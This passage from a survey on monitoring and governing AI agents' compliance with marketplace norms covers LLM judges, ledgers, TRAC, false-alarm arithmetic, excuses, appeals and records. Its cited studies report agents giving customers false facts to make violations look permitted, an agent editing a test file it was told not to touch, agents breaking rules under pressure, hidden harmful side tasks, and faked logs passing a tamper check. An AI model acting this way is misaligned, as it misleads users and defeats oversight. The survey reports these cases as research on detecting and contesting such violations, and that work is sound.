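| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82–90% | 21–39% |
| GPT-5 | 78–84% | 28–47% |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 26–32% | 1–2% |
| Qwen3-8B after training on 1,400 airline examples | 87–89% | 39–51% |

Small error rates add up over a conversation. A judge that was right on 95 percent of turns, with independent errors, would judge every turn of a 17-turn conversation correctly only 42 percent of the time. The last two rows are encouraging for an operator with a limited budget, because training on one industry's guidelines made a small model competitive with much larger ones in all three industries.

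Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5's most common mistake was matching a turn to the wrong guideline. It was also too strict with some compliant turns, for example by demanding exact wording where a guideline allowed paraphrase. It was too lenient with some violations, such as when an agent kept talking to a customer it should have transferred to a human. The benchmark probably understates how well these judges detect ordinary violations, because Yang and colleagues favoured violations that another model had failed to detect.

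In the simulations by Ye and Steinhardt, a cheap model and a more expensive one, both used as judges, agreed on 81 to 89 percent of the agents, and the cheap model tended to miss violations. This is weaker evidence than agreement with people would be.

### Violations that no single step reveals

Suppose a buyer's agent may spend up to €100 on an order and €250 a day without its owner's approval. It places three €90 orders in one day. Each order is within the first limit, but together they cost €270 and exceed the second. A monitor that checks each order in isolation cannot detect this, however accurate it is, because the violation depends on the day's total.

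*Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example and distinguishes four ways that steps can each pass their own check but together produce a violation. The examples here adapt those four ways to the marketplace.

| Type | Example | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative sum | Three €90 orders exceed a daily limit of €250 | A running total for each buyer |
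| Threshold laundering | An order passes a €250 approval check at €210, then another item raises it to €285 | A second check on the final amount |
| Authority creep | Three complaints about a seller require a human moderator. Of four complaints, one program merges two as duplicates and another dismisses one as minor, which leaves two | The original complaints |
| Context collapse | Successive summaries of a dispute omit that an earlier complaint is still under investigation | The original file |

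The same problem can arise with the payment norm. Seller 12 could ask for the buyer's email address on Monday, mention on Tuesday that orders cost five percent less without the commission, and send an account number on Wednesday. A filter that checks each message separately might pass all three, though together they amount to a request for a bank transfer.

The monitor does not always have to reread the whole run. It can check the spending limit at each order using a stored daily total, and C-Trace, the program that checks tool calls against data protection rules, keeps a session history for the same reason. But the operator has to know in advance what to store. If a program deletes the complaints it merges, no later check can recover them. A buyer with three accounts can also split its spending between them. Kurady and colleagues ran no experiment, so they show that such violations can escape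 step-by-step checks but not how common they are.

A complete record of an agent's actions may still lack the fact that determines whether the agent violated a norm, such as whether a seller has the ten-day exception for custom furniture. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) introduces a benchmark of violations that depend on facts the agent cannot see. Wu and Gong reviewed 600 runs by hand and changed 5.3 percent of the labels they had assigned to the test cases. A risky scenario does not always lead to a violation, so each run needs its own label.

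### High success with poor compliance

Checking the whole run can also reveal that an agent completed its task by breaking rules on the way. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, present MAC-Bench, which tests this with 847 rules drawn from sources such as data protection law and security standards. Its 4,128 scenarios take place in simulated databases, file systems and online services that log everything an agent does. Many scenarios add pressure, such as an urgent request from someone claiming to be the chief executive. An auditor then checks the log of each run and calculates

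violation score = Σ wᵣvᵣ / Σ wᵣ

where vᵣ is 1 if the agent broke rule r and 0 otherwise, and wᵣ is the rule's severity. The compliance rate is 1 minus the average violation score, so it measures how much of the rulebook agents kept, not how many runs were free of violations.

Under high pressure, GPT-5 agents completed 98.2 percent of tasks, but their compliance rate was only 35.2 percent, compared with 99.1 percent without pressure. The agents worked in a hierarchy, and a separate comparison using GPT-4o suggests that this arrangement affects results.

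| Arrangement, all under high pressure | Tasks completed | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent that alternates reasoning and action (ReAct) | 88.5% | 72.1% |
| Several agents that debate decisions (ChatDev) | 89.1% | 70.3% |
| Several agents with fixed roles and procedures (MetaGPT) | 91.8% | 65.7% |
| A hierarchy of agents (AutoGen) | 96.8% | 38.5% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the low compliance in the hierarchy to "responsibility diffusion", in which each agent does its part of the task and none considers the policy as a whole. The number of agents cannot fully explain the low compliance, because the debating agents complied almost as well as the single agent. The models in these tests are no longer the best available. The auditor can also be a language model, and its mistakes then affect the compliance rate.

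### Checking old runs against new rules

A marketplace's operators may adopt a rule and want to know which agents broke it last month. Having a model reread every stored run for every new rule is expensive. In *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026), one model instead reads each run once and writes a ledger, a factual account of what the agent did, to whom and with what result. This model is not given the rules that will be checked later. Another model then receives the ledger and one rule, and rates from 1 to 10 how suspicious the run is.

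They tested the method on 900 runs from three existing benchmarks. With the same model, reading the ledger was significantly more accurate than rereading the run on four of eight sets of rules, and not significantly different on the other four. The largest gains were on rules reworded to leave out the names of the agents' tools. Results were mixed on rules that combine several facts. On one benchmark, where such rules required counting orders and adding up amounts, a larger model did better by rereading the run. The ledger did better on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which some agents secretly carry out a harmful side task. The table shows SHADE-Arena results for four such rules, including a ban on emailing anyone whose address the user never mentioned. AUC is the probability that a run with a violation gets a higher suspicion score than a run without one, so 0.5 is chance.

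| Method | AUC | Violations caught with at most 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 12-billion-parameter model reads the ledger | 0.777 | 60% |
| Same model rereads the whole run | 0.706 | 6% |
| 31-billion-parameter model rereads the whole run | 0.713 | 45% |

Checking one run against eight rules took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) with the ledger, including the tokens used to write it, compared with 240,000 for rereading. The ledger took slightly more tokens than rereading for a single rule, but fewer for two or more.

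The ledger omits whatever its writer considers unimportant. On computer-use tasks, much of the evidence was in long files and command outputs, and the ledger's AUC was 0.770, compared with 0.896 for rereading. The ledger also did worse on rules about what a message said, and it sometimes failed to record whether an action was the user's or the agent's. The marketplace could therefore use ledgers to check a new ban on cancelling paid orders, but it should keep the original messages for the payment norm. Nagarajan and colleagues did not test agents that try to mislead the writer, as a dishonest seller might.

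### Judging directly or translating for a monitor

An operator can have a language model translate text for an ordinary monitor instead of asking the model for a verdict. A person or a model first turns the norm into a formula, which is done once. A model then labels each event in the formula's terms, for example by marking a message as a request for outside payment, and the monitor computes the verdict.

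Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, tested this approach with a program called TRAC. A language model labels the events, and TRAC uses the labels to rewrite a temporal-logic formula after each event, a method called progression. They used logs of agents planning truck deliveries, cooking in a text game and running simulated science experiments. Small models that labelled events for TRAC matched or outperformed much larger models that judged the logs directly. Giving the models that judged directly the correct label for every event did not reliably help, which suggests that they had trouble with the order of events rather than with recognising them.

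A second experiment tested this weakness with artificial logs. When the rule was simply that A must happen and B must happen later, smaller models became less accurate once about ten steps separated A from B, and eventually did little better than guessing. The largest models handled gaps of up to 1,000 steps on this rule, but their accuracy also fell with distance on more complex rules. It also fell when they had to check more of these complex rules at once or when each step contained more irrelevant detail.

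The experimental setup partly explains why these results favour TRAC. Alamdari and colleagues defined the correct answers by applying the same formulas TRAC uses to perfect labels. They wrote those formulas by hand or converted them from an existing formal language, so the experiments did not test whether a model can turn an everyday norm into the right formula.

| | Model judges the record | Model labels events, monitor applies a formula |
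|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Better suited to norms that are hard to formalise | Better on order, timing and counts, if the labels are right |
| Cost | Rereads the record or a ledger for each new norm | Someone must write and test the formula, but each label can serve several norms |
| Repeatability | May change with the wording of the norm or from one run to the next | Same labels always give the same verdict |
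| Typical errors | Applies the wrong norm, adds requirements, overlooks an omission | Wrong label, or a wrong formula that affects every case |

Repeatability matters when a seller disputes a verdict. Yang and colleagues ran each general-purpose judge four times on every conversation and averaged the results to reduce chance variation. When Nagarajan and colleagues reworded rules without changing their meaning, the AUC of the smaller model that rereads whole runs fell from 0.971 to 0.816 on one benchmark. A formula gives the same verdict each time it is applied to stored labels, but a model asked to label the same message again may label it differently.

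An error in a formula is more consistent and may be easier to find. If a model translates the shipping norm as "within three days of the order" instead of "within three days of payment", the monitor will penalise sellers whose buyers pay late. A test case in which the parcel left on Friday would expose the mistake, but the two runs of order 7 would not, because the parcel left on Thursday in one and after the weekend in the other.

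Labelling errors can have lasting effects too. If the model misses a payment, the monitor never activates the obligation to ship. If it mislabels one harmless message as a request for outside payment, the formula that permanently bans such requests becomes false and stays false. Alamdari and colleagues therefore added a version of TRAC that resets after each violation.

TRAC can also look ahead. It has the agent's model generate several possible continuations and calculates the share that would break a rule within the next three steps. If this share is too high, it intervenes in one of three ways:

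- It generates five alternative outputs and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds a reminder to the prompt about the part of the rule the agent has yet to satisfy.
- It uses the output of a copy of the model whose only instruction is to follow the rules.

For every model and environment tested, at least one of these methods reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance. The company that runs seller 12 could use such a method to prevent late shipments, but the marketplace could not, because it has no access to the seller's model and cannot generate its possible next steps.

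### False alarms when violations are rare

A monitor with a modest false-alarm rate can still be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. Let b be the share of orders with a violation, t the share of violations the monitor detects, and f the share of harmless orders it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are correct is

bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

Suppose the marketplace handles 10,000 orders, and sellers ask for outside payment in 100 of them. The first two rows of the table apply error rates from the studies above to these orders, and the last two rows use hypothetical rates.

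| Monitor | Violations detected | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 in the pilot: detects 49%, wrongly flags 4% | 49 | 396 | 11% |
| Ledger reader: detects 60%, wrongly flags 10% | 60 | 990 | 6% |
| Detects 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| Detects 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 95 | 10 | 91% |

About a fifth of the cases in the pilot's stories were violations, and roughly three quarters of ChatGPT-4's alarms were correct. At the same error rates, only one in nine alarms would be correct in the marketplace, where violations are rarer. A benchmark with many violations can therefore make a monitor look much more useful than it will be in practice.

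False alarms also accumulate when a model judges every message separately. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages and its errors are independent, an order with ten harmless messages has almost a 10 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

False alarms can outnumber correct ones even when violations are common. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to pose as a customer and provoke a flight-booking agent into breaking its rules. A language model helped judge compliance with four of the 20 rules. Two people then labelled 208 cases under these four rules and found violations in about a fifth. The judge agreed with them in only 39.6 percent of cases, with 121 false alarms and 4 misses. Every alarm it raised about the rule requiring the agent to get confirmation before changing a booking was false.

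The false alarms also distorted the training, which rewarded the simulated customer for violations. With one training method, alarms about the confirmation rule rose from 133 to 302, but a deterministic check confirmed none of them. A marketplace that paid bounties for violations verified by a language model would give buyers' agents a similar incentive to find messages that make the model report violations that didn't happen.

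The marketplace can reduce false alarms by sending every flagged order to a second check. Suppose this check confirms 95 percent of real violations and wrongly confirms 4 percent of false alarms. With ChatGPT-4's rates from the pilot, it would reduce 445 flagged orders to about 47 correct alarms and 16 false ones, so about three quarters of the remaining alarms would be correct. This assumes the two checks make independent errors, which is unlikely if both use the same model. The second check also cannot catch the 51 violations the first one missed.

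## Does a detected violation show that the agent did wrong?

In the late run of order 7, the monitor's verdict shows only that seller 12 did not ship by Friday. The seller may not have known the three-day rule, or a flood in its warehouse may have kept it from shipping on time. It may have had a good reason to hold the parcel back, such as a fire risk in a batch of chargers. Or another agent may have caused the failure, such as a carrier that never came. The parties can find this out by questioning one another along the chain of contracts. A late fee makes sense for a seller that ignored the rule, but it would not prevent delays caused by floods.

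### Excuses and justifications

An excuse reduces or removes the blame for an act that was still wrong, according to several philosophers' definitions quoted in *The Grounds of Excuses* (van Loon, 2023). A justification is a reason not to sanction the agent at all. The flood is an excuse, and the fire risk is a justification.

*Representing Excuses in Social Dependence Networks* (Boella, van der Torre and Villata, 2009) distinguishes five classes of excuse. The table applies them to order 7.

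| Basis of the excuse | What seller 12 might claim | What the marketplace could check |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | It never received the three-day rule | Its record of sending the rule |
| Power | Its warehouse flooded | The carrier's report of a failed collection |
| Conflicting norms | A safety rule made it hold batteries for five days | The text of both rules |
| Interpretation | It thought printing a label counted as shipping | The definition it received |
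| Common behaviour | Other sellers ship late too | Other sellers' records |

Boella and colleagues suggest that an excuse based on conflicting norms preserves other agents' trust better than one based on interpretation. The boundary between excuses and justifications is blurred, since a seller that obeyed a safety rule could reasonably claim that it deserves no penalty.

### Five kinds of violation

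Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, call an intentional violation "disobedience" and divide it into four types. Unintentional violations form a fifth category. The examples below come from the marketplace.

| Type | Example | Reason offered | Attitude to publicity | Attitude to the sanction | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintentional violation | A seller misreads the deadline | Excuse | Indifferent | Wants to avoid it | Often a milder penalty, clearer rules |
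| Direct disobedience | A seller secretly asks for bank transfers to save the commission | No justification | Hides the act | Wants to avoid it | Sanction, review of the monitoring |
| Justified exception | A seller holds back dangerous chargers | Justification | Indifferent | Expects a waiver | Sanction waived or reduced |
| Civil disobedience | A seller publicly asks for transfers in protest at the commission | Explanation of why the rule should change | Wants attention | Accepts it | Sanction, protest recorded for a review of the norm |
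| Trolling | A seller asks for transfers and boasts about being suspended | None | Wants attention | Wants it | Sanction, no say in reform |

Their example of civil disobedience is a social network that bans images of female nipples. Activists post them anyway and accept being banned, because they want to promote breast cancer checks and acceptance of breastfeeding. Their example of a troll is a driverless car that always speeds because its owner wants to show that fines do not matter to the rich.

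An institution cannot observe intentions, so it has to classify a case from evidence. The architecture of Slavkovik and colleagues does this in three stages:

1. **Monitor.** The institution determines which norm instances apply and which of them the agent broke. If there are none, the case ends. If evidence or a reason is missing, the institution tries to obtain it and then checks whether it can waive the sanction.
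2. **Classify.** A valid excuse makes the violation unintentional. Civil disobedience requires a public declaration, a valid explanation, an explicit protest and a willingness to accept the sanction. Trolling requires a public declaration, no reason, signs such as boasting, and evidence that the agent wants the sanction. Everything else is direct disobedience.
3. **Respond.** Each type has its own procedure, as in the last column of the table.

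Every observed event becomes a recorded case, and each violation receives exactly one type. If new evidence changes the type, the institution records the change instead of overwriting the old entry.

### Two speeding taxis

In two of the paper's examples, a driverless taxi exceeds a 50 km/h limit, once to arrive sooner on a dry, empty road and once when its passenger has a medical emergency.

| Step | Taxi in a hurry | Taxi with a medical emergency |
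|---|---|---|
| Norm | The limit applies, and the taxi broke it | The limit applies, and the taxi broke it |
| Reason offered | It wanted to save time, which is no justification | The passenger needed urgent treatment |
| Check of the reason | No justification to check | The route led to a hospital, which admitted the passenger |
| Waiver | No | Yes, if the policy allows one for emergencies |
| Type | Direct disobedience | Justified exception |
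| Response | Fine, review of the monitoring | Fine waived, violation stays on record |

Slavkovik and colleagues do not specify what would prove an emergency, so the hospital's admission record is only one possible proof. If the taxi claimed an emergency but drove to a shopping centre, the claim would fail the check and the case would count as direct disobedience.

A passenger may also be the one who decided to break the rule. In an example from *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026), a taxi refuses to make an illegal U-turn for a passenger who needs a hospital, and the passenger forces it to turn. Slavkovik and colleagues would let a user override a refusal on legal grounds if the user understands that the act violates a norm and accepts liability. A traffic camera would record the same illegal turn whether the taxi or the passenger chose it,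 so the institution also needs a record of the override.

### Separating norms from the policy on sanctions

Slavkovik and colleagues separate the normative system N, which determines when a norm applies and what breaks it, from the enforcement policy P, which determines the sanctions and the reasons that count. The emergency waiver belongs to P and requires four conditions:

waiver = violation ∧ justification offered ∧ justification validated ∧ waiver permitted by P

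If the speed limit itself contained an exception for emergencies, the second taxi would have complied and the institution would have no violation to record. In the marketplace, the ten-day limit for custom furniture belongs in N, because a furniture maker that ships on day eight has not violated the norm. A waiver for floods belongs in P. The operator can then count how often it waives the late fee and revise the norm if the same reason keeps recurring.

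The norm language of Yan and colleagues also represents sanctions separately, so agents can decide locally how to apply them. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes policies that specify in advance when an obligation may be waived. This makes decisions more predictable, but the listed waivers cannot cover emergencies that nobody foresaw.

### What only the agent can supply

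An observer may not know which other norms or facts the agent took into account. In an example from *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (2022), Alice's phone rings during a meeting because a family member is calling urgently. Bob's agent also accepts that a phone should ring for urgent calls, but without an explanation from Alice's agent, it would assume that only the rule on silence in meetings applied and would sanction her.

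The explanation need not reveal everything. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (2024) simulated a pandemic in which agents gave reasons for departing from norms. Agents that chose their reasons according to the values at stake resolved conflicts better while sharing less information. A taxi could disclose that it drove to a hospital without revealing the passenger's diagnosis.

Agents also need a way to decide when a violation is worthwhile. *PAVE* (2026) presents language-model agents that assess whether breaking a rule is legitimate. In its example, an agent breaks a rule at an intersection during a fire evacuation but complies there the next day, when there is no fire.

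Slavkovik and colleagues propose comparing options in pairs. JW(a‖b) is the total weight of the reasons for choosing a over b, and RW(a‖b) is the weight of the reasons against choosing b instead of a. Option a is acceptable if JW(a‖b) ≥ RW(b‖a), and the agent must prefer it if RW(a‖b) > JW(b‖a). Suppose, for illustration, that the activists' public protest has a JW of 8 and an RW of 5 when compared with obeying, while obeying has a JW of 4 and an RW of 3 when compared with protest. Protest is acceptable because 8 ≥ 3, and the agent must prefer it because 5 > 4. If the wish to avoid a ban raised the JW of obeying to 5, both options would be acceptable. The network would have access only to the post and any reasons the agent gave, not to the weights.

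The classification therefore depends heavily on what agents disclose. Direct disobedience is intentional by definition, but it is also the default category, so it includes sellers that did not know the rule but fail to say so or cannot prove it. The label alone doesn't show that a seller meant to break the rule.

### Agents that invent justifications

The institution has to check the reasons because agents sometimes make them up. *The Agent Knew* (2026) examined 894 actions by four models from 2025 on a customer-service benchmark. The agent told the customer something false that made the action look permitted, such as that a booking was less than 24 hours old, before 26 percent of the 227 actions that violated policy and before none of the 667 permitted actions. In a separate test of four other models, between 5 and 71 percent of reports were false when the agent had broken a rule after reading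 the decisive fact. In a further sample, 70 percent of reports were false when the agent had asked for permission after acting, and 8 percent otherwise.

A reviewer can check a false date against a booking record, but an agent can also reinterpret the rule without stating anything false. In excerpts from *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), an agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro edited a test file it had been told not to modify, reasoning that the ban might be meant for normal cases and that this was a special one. A reviewer has to decide whether the rule allows that reading.

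Slavkovik and colleagues set a low minimum for validating a reason. It must be relevant, fit the recorded account and not contradict any reliable evidence available. An invented emergency could pass if there were no evidence either way. The policy can require more, such as a hospital record from a taxi that claims an emergency, but then a taxi whose passenger recovered on the way might have to pay.

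Rejected lies also need a cost. Suppose the fine is F and a false justification succeeds with probability q. A silent agent pays F, while a lying agent pays (1 − q)F on average, so lying is always worth trying. An extra penalty L for a rejected lie removes the gain if

L ≥ qF / (1 − q)

With a fine of €100 and a 20 percent chance of success, the penalty L must be at least €25, rising to €100 at a 50 percent chance. If the institution cannot tell a lie from a true claim without proof, this penalty will also discourage honest sellers from explaining themselves.

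The marketplace could instead give less weight to claims from sellers that have lied before. Ye and Steinhardt designed such a score for agents that report violations:

reliability = (2 + a) / (3 + a + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

where a is the number of accurate reports, f the number of false ones and k a penalty factor. Applied to justifications with k = 3, a new seller would start at 0.67, fall to 0.33 after one false claim and to 0.17 after two. Five true claims would then bring it back only to 0.41. A low score should lead to closer checks, not automatic rejection, because a seller that lied about a flood last year may have a real one now.

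Slavkovik and colleagues ran no experiment. They argue that a toy system in a narrow domain would have taught them no more about the design's weaknesses than conceptual analysis. But an experiment could measure how often the classifier is wrong. For example, researchers could test it on simulated sellers whose true reasons they know, including some that lie.

### Contesting a verdict

Slavkovik and colleagues also acknowledge that they treat the institution as infallible and leave appeals to future work. This gap is serious because monitors lose scans and language-model judges raise false alarms. An agent that offers an excuse or a justification concedes that a violation occurred, but a seller wrongly flagged for shipping late needs to deny it. The seller could include this denial in its account of events, but the institution that made the mistake would then judge the denial.

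The mechanisms that Ye and Steinhardt tested don't let an accused agent reply. The simplest removed every reported agent. When the violators were models fine-tuned on harmful data, it removed compliant agents almost as fast as violators in two of three environments. Adding a small language model to check reports improved results in all 12 settings, but that model received only the accuser's side.

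*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes contesting a decision from seeking recourse. People who contest a decision consider it wrong, whereas people who seek recourse accept it as correct but want to reverse it. A suspended seller that pays its late fees to regain its account is seeking recourse.

*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) treats an appeal as a structured dialogue in which the person affected can challenge the input, the algorithm or the output. For order 7, seller 12 might argue that a scan is missing, that the monitor counted from the wrong day, or that the fee is too high. The institution must show that its decision satisfies the agreed rules, and explaining how it reached the decision is not enough. For example, a lender that says it considered an applicant's age has not shown that doing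 so was lawful.

Suppose the carrier's scanner failed on Friday and the marketplace charged seller 12 a late fee. The dialogue could start with the bare claim that the parcel was late, which the seller can simply deny. The marketplace then has to give a reason, which is that no scan arrived before midnight. Seller 12 replies that the buyer received the parcel at nine on Saturday morning and that delivery takes at least twelve hours. The appeal succeeds if the marketplace has no stronger argument, and fails if the seller runs out of arguments first. Bare claims are the weakest arguments in this scheme and those based on observed facts are generally the strongest, though a party can still challenge an incorrect observation.

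Someone has to decide which argument is stronger, and the marketplace has an interest in the result. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) therefore calls for impartial reviewers, with guaranteed access to the record, to reconsider the decision within a set time. People must also know how to appeal, and a successful appeal must lead to a remedy.

### Records that make an appeal possible

In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) proposes ten questions that a later reader must be able to answer from a record in order to explain a decision, see its limits, repeat it and challenge it. The answers below are for an appeal over order 7 that seller 12 lost because the carrier found no scanner fault.

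| Question | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| What was claimed, and by whom? | The monitor reported a late shipment |
| Why was the matter unsettled? | Seller 12 said that the scanner had failed |
| What evidence was considered? | The payment time, the scans and the carrier's fault report |
| Who decided? | A named appeals reviewer |
| Which rule applied, and how? | The three-day rule, with a carrier scan counting as shipping |
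| What was the result, and its scope? | A late fee for order 7 only |
| What does the result not establish? | That seller 12 was late on purpose |
| What must remain true? | The carrier's fault report is correct |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | The date calculation, but not the judgement about the fault report |
| How can someone challenge it? | New evidence, sent to an outside reviewer |

Brandes examined 25 statements from an EU database in which online platforms give reasons for restricting content or accounts. None included an appeal route, and 18 had no free text explaining why the rule applied to the item. One platform had filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". The sample is small, and the public database has no field for appeal routes. EU law requires platforms to include them in the notices sent to affected users, but Brandes did not examine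 those notices.

The timing of the reasons matters too. Brandes points out that US courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds it gave at the time and distrust reasons it adds later. The marketplace could apply the same test to sellers. A seller that reports a fire risk on Wednesday is more credible than one that mentions it after being fined.

Records can also be incomplete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a firm whose policy requires a person to approve certain emails through a separate server. Like a missing scan, a missing approval proves a violation only if the server's log is complete. Zhao proves that records written only by the audited party cannot establish that it complied, since it could have left out a violation. Signing the records doesn't help, because a signature protects only what is in the log. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems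 to support automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. According to Zhao, however, it does not specify which records settle a particular claim.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this problem on software that runs language-model agents and records what they do. They made one of these programs write false records in 28 runs, and its own tamper check accepted all of them. A second log kept outside the software exposed 64 of 66 alterations in another set of records and raised no false alarms on 84 clean ones. The second log also has to be complete. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) considers gateways that answer an agent's request only after storing a durable record of the decision, so a logging failure can halt the agent's work.

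The same reasoning applies to the institution. If the marketplace holds the only record of order 7, seller 12 cannot show that a scan has gone missing. If the seller kept a signed receipt from the carrier, it would have evidence that the marketplace could not delete or rewrite.

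## How are norms communicated to an agent that joins?

A seller that never received the three-day rule has an excuse for shipping late, so the marketplace needs a reliable way to give new agents its norms. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) notes that this is difficult in open systems because newcomers may not share the system's vocabulary and some norms may exist only in the members' habits. According to *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (2020), agents receive explicit norms from other agents or from an authority. The agent then decides whether to adopt each norm, either immediately or when the norm first applies.

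### What a newcomer has to learn

Seller 12 needs more than the sentence "ship within three days of payment" to comply with the shipping norm.

| What it has to learn | Shipping norm |
|---|---|
| Which norms bind its role | Sellers must ship within three days of payment |
| What the terms mean | A scan by an approved carrier counts as shipping, a printed label does not |
| The deadline | Midnight at the end of the third day, in the marketplace's time zone |
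| The sanction | A late fee |
| Who monitors, and on whose reports | The marketplace's monitor, using reports from the payment service and the carrier |
| How it will hear of changes | A message to its registered address, two weeks ahead |

An agent that replaces another must also learn which commitments it inherits. *An Organization-oriented Model for Agent Societies* (Dignum, Meyer and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a rule that whoever takes up a role must also take over the contracts its previous holder accepted. If seller 12's owner replaced it with a new agent on Wednesday, the new agent would have to learn about order 7 and its Friday deadline as well as the general rule.

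Some agents also have to learn the norms of several organisations at once. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient who is registered at a clinic in one country and wants a vaccination near his home in another. The countries keep medical records in different formats, and the rules on who is eligible can change when a new variant of the virus appears. To book an appointment, the patient's agent may have to combine several policies and resolve the inconsistencies between them.

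### A contract for each role

OperA, a model by Dignum and colleagues, treats agents as black boxes that may not have been programmed with the society's norms. Each agent therefore makes a social contract with the society when it takes up a role, much as an employee does with a company. The contract states the role, the rules and permitted interactions, the period, the price or conditions, and the sanctions.

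Dignum and colleagues describe a trading society in which new agents register with a registrar, and a market master then introduces sellers to buyers. Separate interaction contracts cover individual deals. In one, a seller has two days to hand over a bicycle, and the buyer then has one day to pay 500 for it. If the seller is late, the exchange is cancelled. Contracts can also name the agents that monitor compliance and apply sanctions, so each party learns who will check its conduct.

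Singh and colleagues list four ways to start enrolment: the agent applies, the organisation invites it, a third party introduces them, or a third party requires them to enrol. The two sides may then exchange several proposals before they agree. If seller 12 negotiated a four-day limit, the monitor would have to check that seller's orders against the seller's own contract instead of the general rule.

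An agent that accepts a contract must be able to judge whether it can keep the terms. In OperA, a gatekeeper decides which agents to admit to a role. A later extension lets the designer list the abilities each role requires, such as perceiving certain facts or sending certain messages, and the gatekeeper asks applicants whether they have them. Because an agent may overstate its abilities, the gatekeeper can also demand a certificate from a trusted third party or give the applicant a trial run.

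### A registry to consult

A registry holds the current norms, and agents can look up those for their role. In JaCaMo, the organisational artefacts can serve this purpose. A registry keeps the norms out of the agents' own code. This matters because, as Hübner (2015) points out in *Normative Programming*, agents cannot reason about norms that a designer fixed in advance, and nobody can change those norms during a run.

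An agent that can access a norm can't necessarily use it. Alechina and colleagues note that agents written in Jason, JaCaMo's agent language, can take on roles through the artefacts but have no explicit mechanism for reasoning about norms, deadlines and sanctions. The agents' programmers have to supply one. An agent also has to know when to consult the registry again.

### Notices as each situation arises

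A mediator can do most of this work for the agent by recognising each norm instance and notifying the agent of it. The agent then receives "ship order 7 by Friday or pay the late fee" and doesn't need to know how the marketplace counts three days. In *A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*, Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues deliver norm instances to N-2APL agents this way, through a shared data store.

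However, notices are a poor basis for planning. A seller that first learns of the three-day limit when a buyer pays may already have accepted more orders than it can pack in time. It should know the general rule before it lists any goods.

### Announcements, word of mouth and silence

The marketplace could announce its norms to everyone. This requires no record of which agent has which role, but each agent has to pick out the norms that apply to it. A newcomer also misses earlier announcements unless the marketplace repeats them.

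Other agents can also pass norms on. Hollander and Wu (2011), in *The Current State of Normative Agent-Based Systems*, expect normative agents to do this actively and passively, and point out that a norm's spread depends on how the agents are connected. If a newcomer asks a rival about the shipping norm, the rival might give the wrong deadline, such as "three working days", either by mistake or because it wants the newcomer to be late.

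Finally, the marketplace could block forbidden acts without telling agents the norms. Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in the special issue *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, mention that this can be done from outside the agent by withholding its messages or undoing the effects of its actions. The agent only has to handle refusals, but it may misinterpret them. A seller whose message about a bank transfer is blocked might conclude that the words "bank transfer" are forbidden and rephrase the offer. The seller also can't learn about obligations, such as having to ship a parcel, from blocked messages.

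### What each method costs in messages

Suppose the marketplace has 1,000 agents, 200 in each of five roles, and 40 norms. Five norms apply to everyone and each role has seven more, so every agent has to know 12. Ten agents join and ten leave each day, so 300 join over 30 days. In the same period, the marketplace changes one general norm and two role norms, so it must deliver 1,000 + 200 + 200 = 1,400 updates. Five new norm instances apply to each agent every day.

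| Method | Calculation for 30 days | Messages | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role contract | An offer and an answer for each arrival and each update: 2 × (300 + 1,400) | 3,400 | Judge the terms and accept or refuse them |
| Registry that notifies affected agents | A query and an answer for each arrival, a notice for each update: 2 × 300 + 1,400 | 2,000 | Find and interpret the norms for its role |
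| Registry that agents query daily | 2 × 1,000 × 30 | 60,000 | The same, and remember to check |
| Notice of each norm instance | 5 × 1,000 × 30 | 150,000 | Act on a specific instruction |
| Daily announcement of all norms | 1,000 × 30 | 30,000 | Pick out the norms for its role |
| Word from other agents | See below | About 10,300 | Ask around, decide whom to believe, pass changes on |
| Blocking alone | Up to six refusals for each arrival and one for each update: 6 × 300 + 1,400 | Up to 3,200 | Cope with refusals |

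For word of mouth, suppose each newcomer asks three members, which takes 6 × 300 = 1,800 messages. Each agent that hears of a change then tells three others chosen at random. The share s of agents that eventually hear of it satisfies

s = 1 − e^(−3s)

which gives about 94 percent. Each change takes about 2,800 messages, and some 60 agents never hear of it. The row for blocking assumes that six of an agent's 12 norms are prohibitions the gateway can block, and that one refusal is enough to teach each of them.

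Even the method that sends the most messages sends only one every 17 seconds, so the number of messages should rarely determine which method to use. Their length may matter more, because a language model would have to process every copy of a norm that is delivered. The daily announcement delivers 1.2 million copies of individual norms in a month, compared with 5,000 for the contracts. The contracts need 1,400 more messages than the registry with notices because agents answer every amendment, but these answers give the marketplace evidence that the agents received it.

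### A shared vocabulary

A norm's wording is useless to an agent that interprets its terms differently. OperA therefore includes a communicative framework with four parts: the domain vocabulary, the types of message, the language for messages and the language for their content. Dignum and colleagues give the example

```
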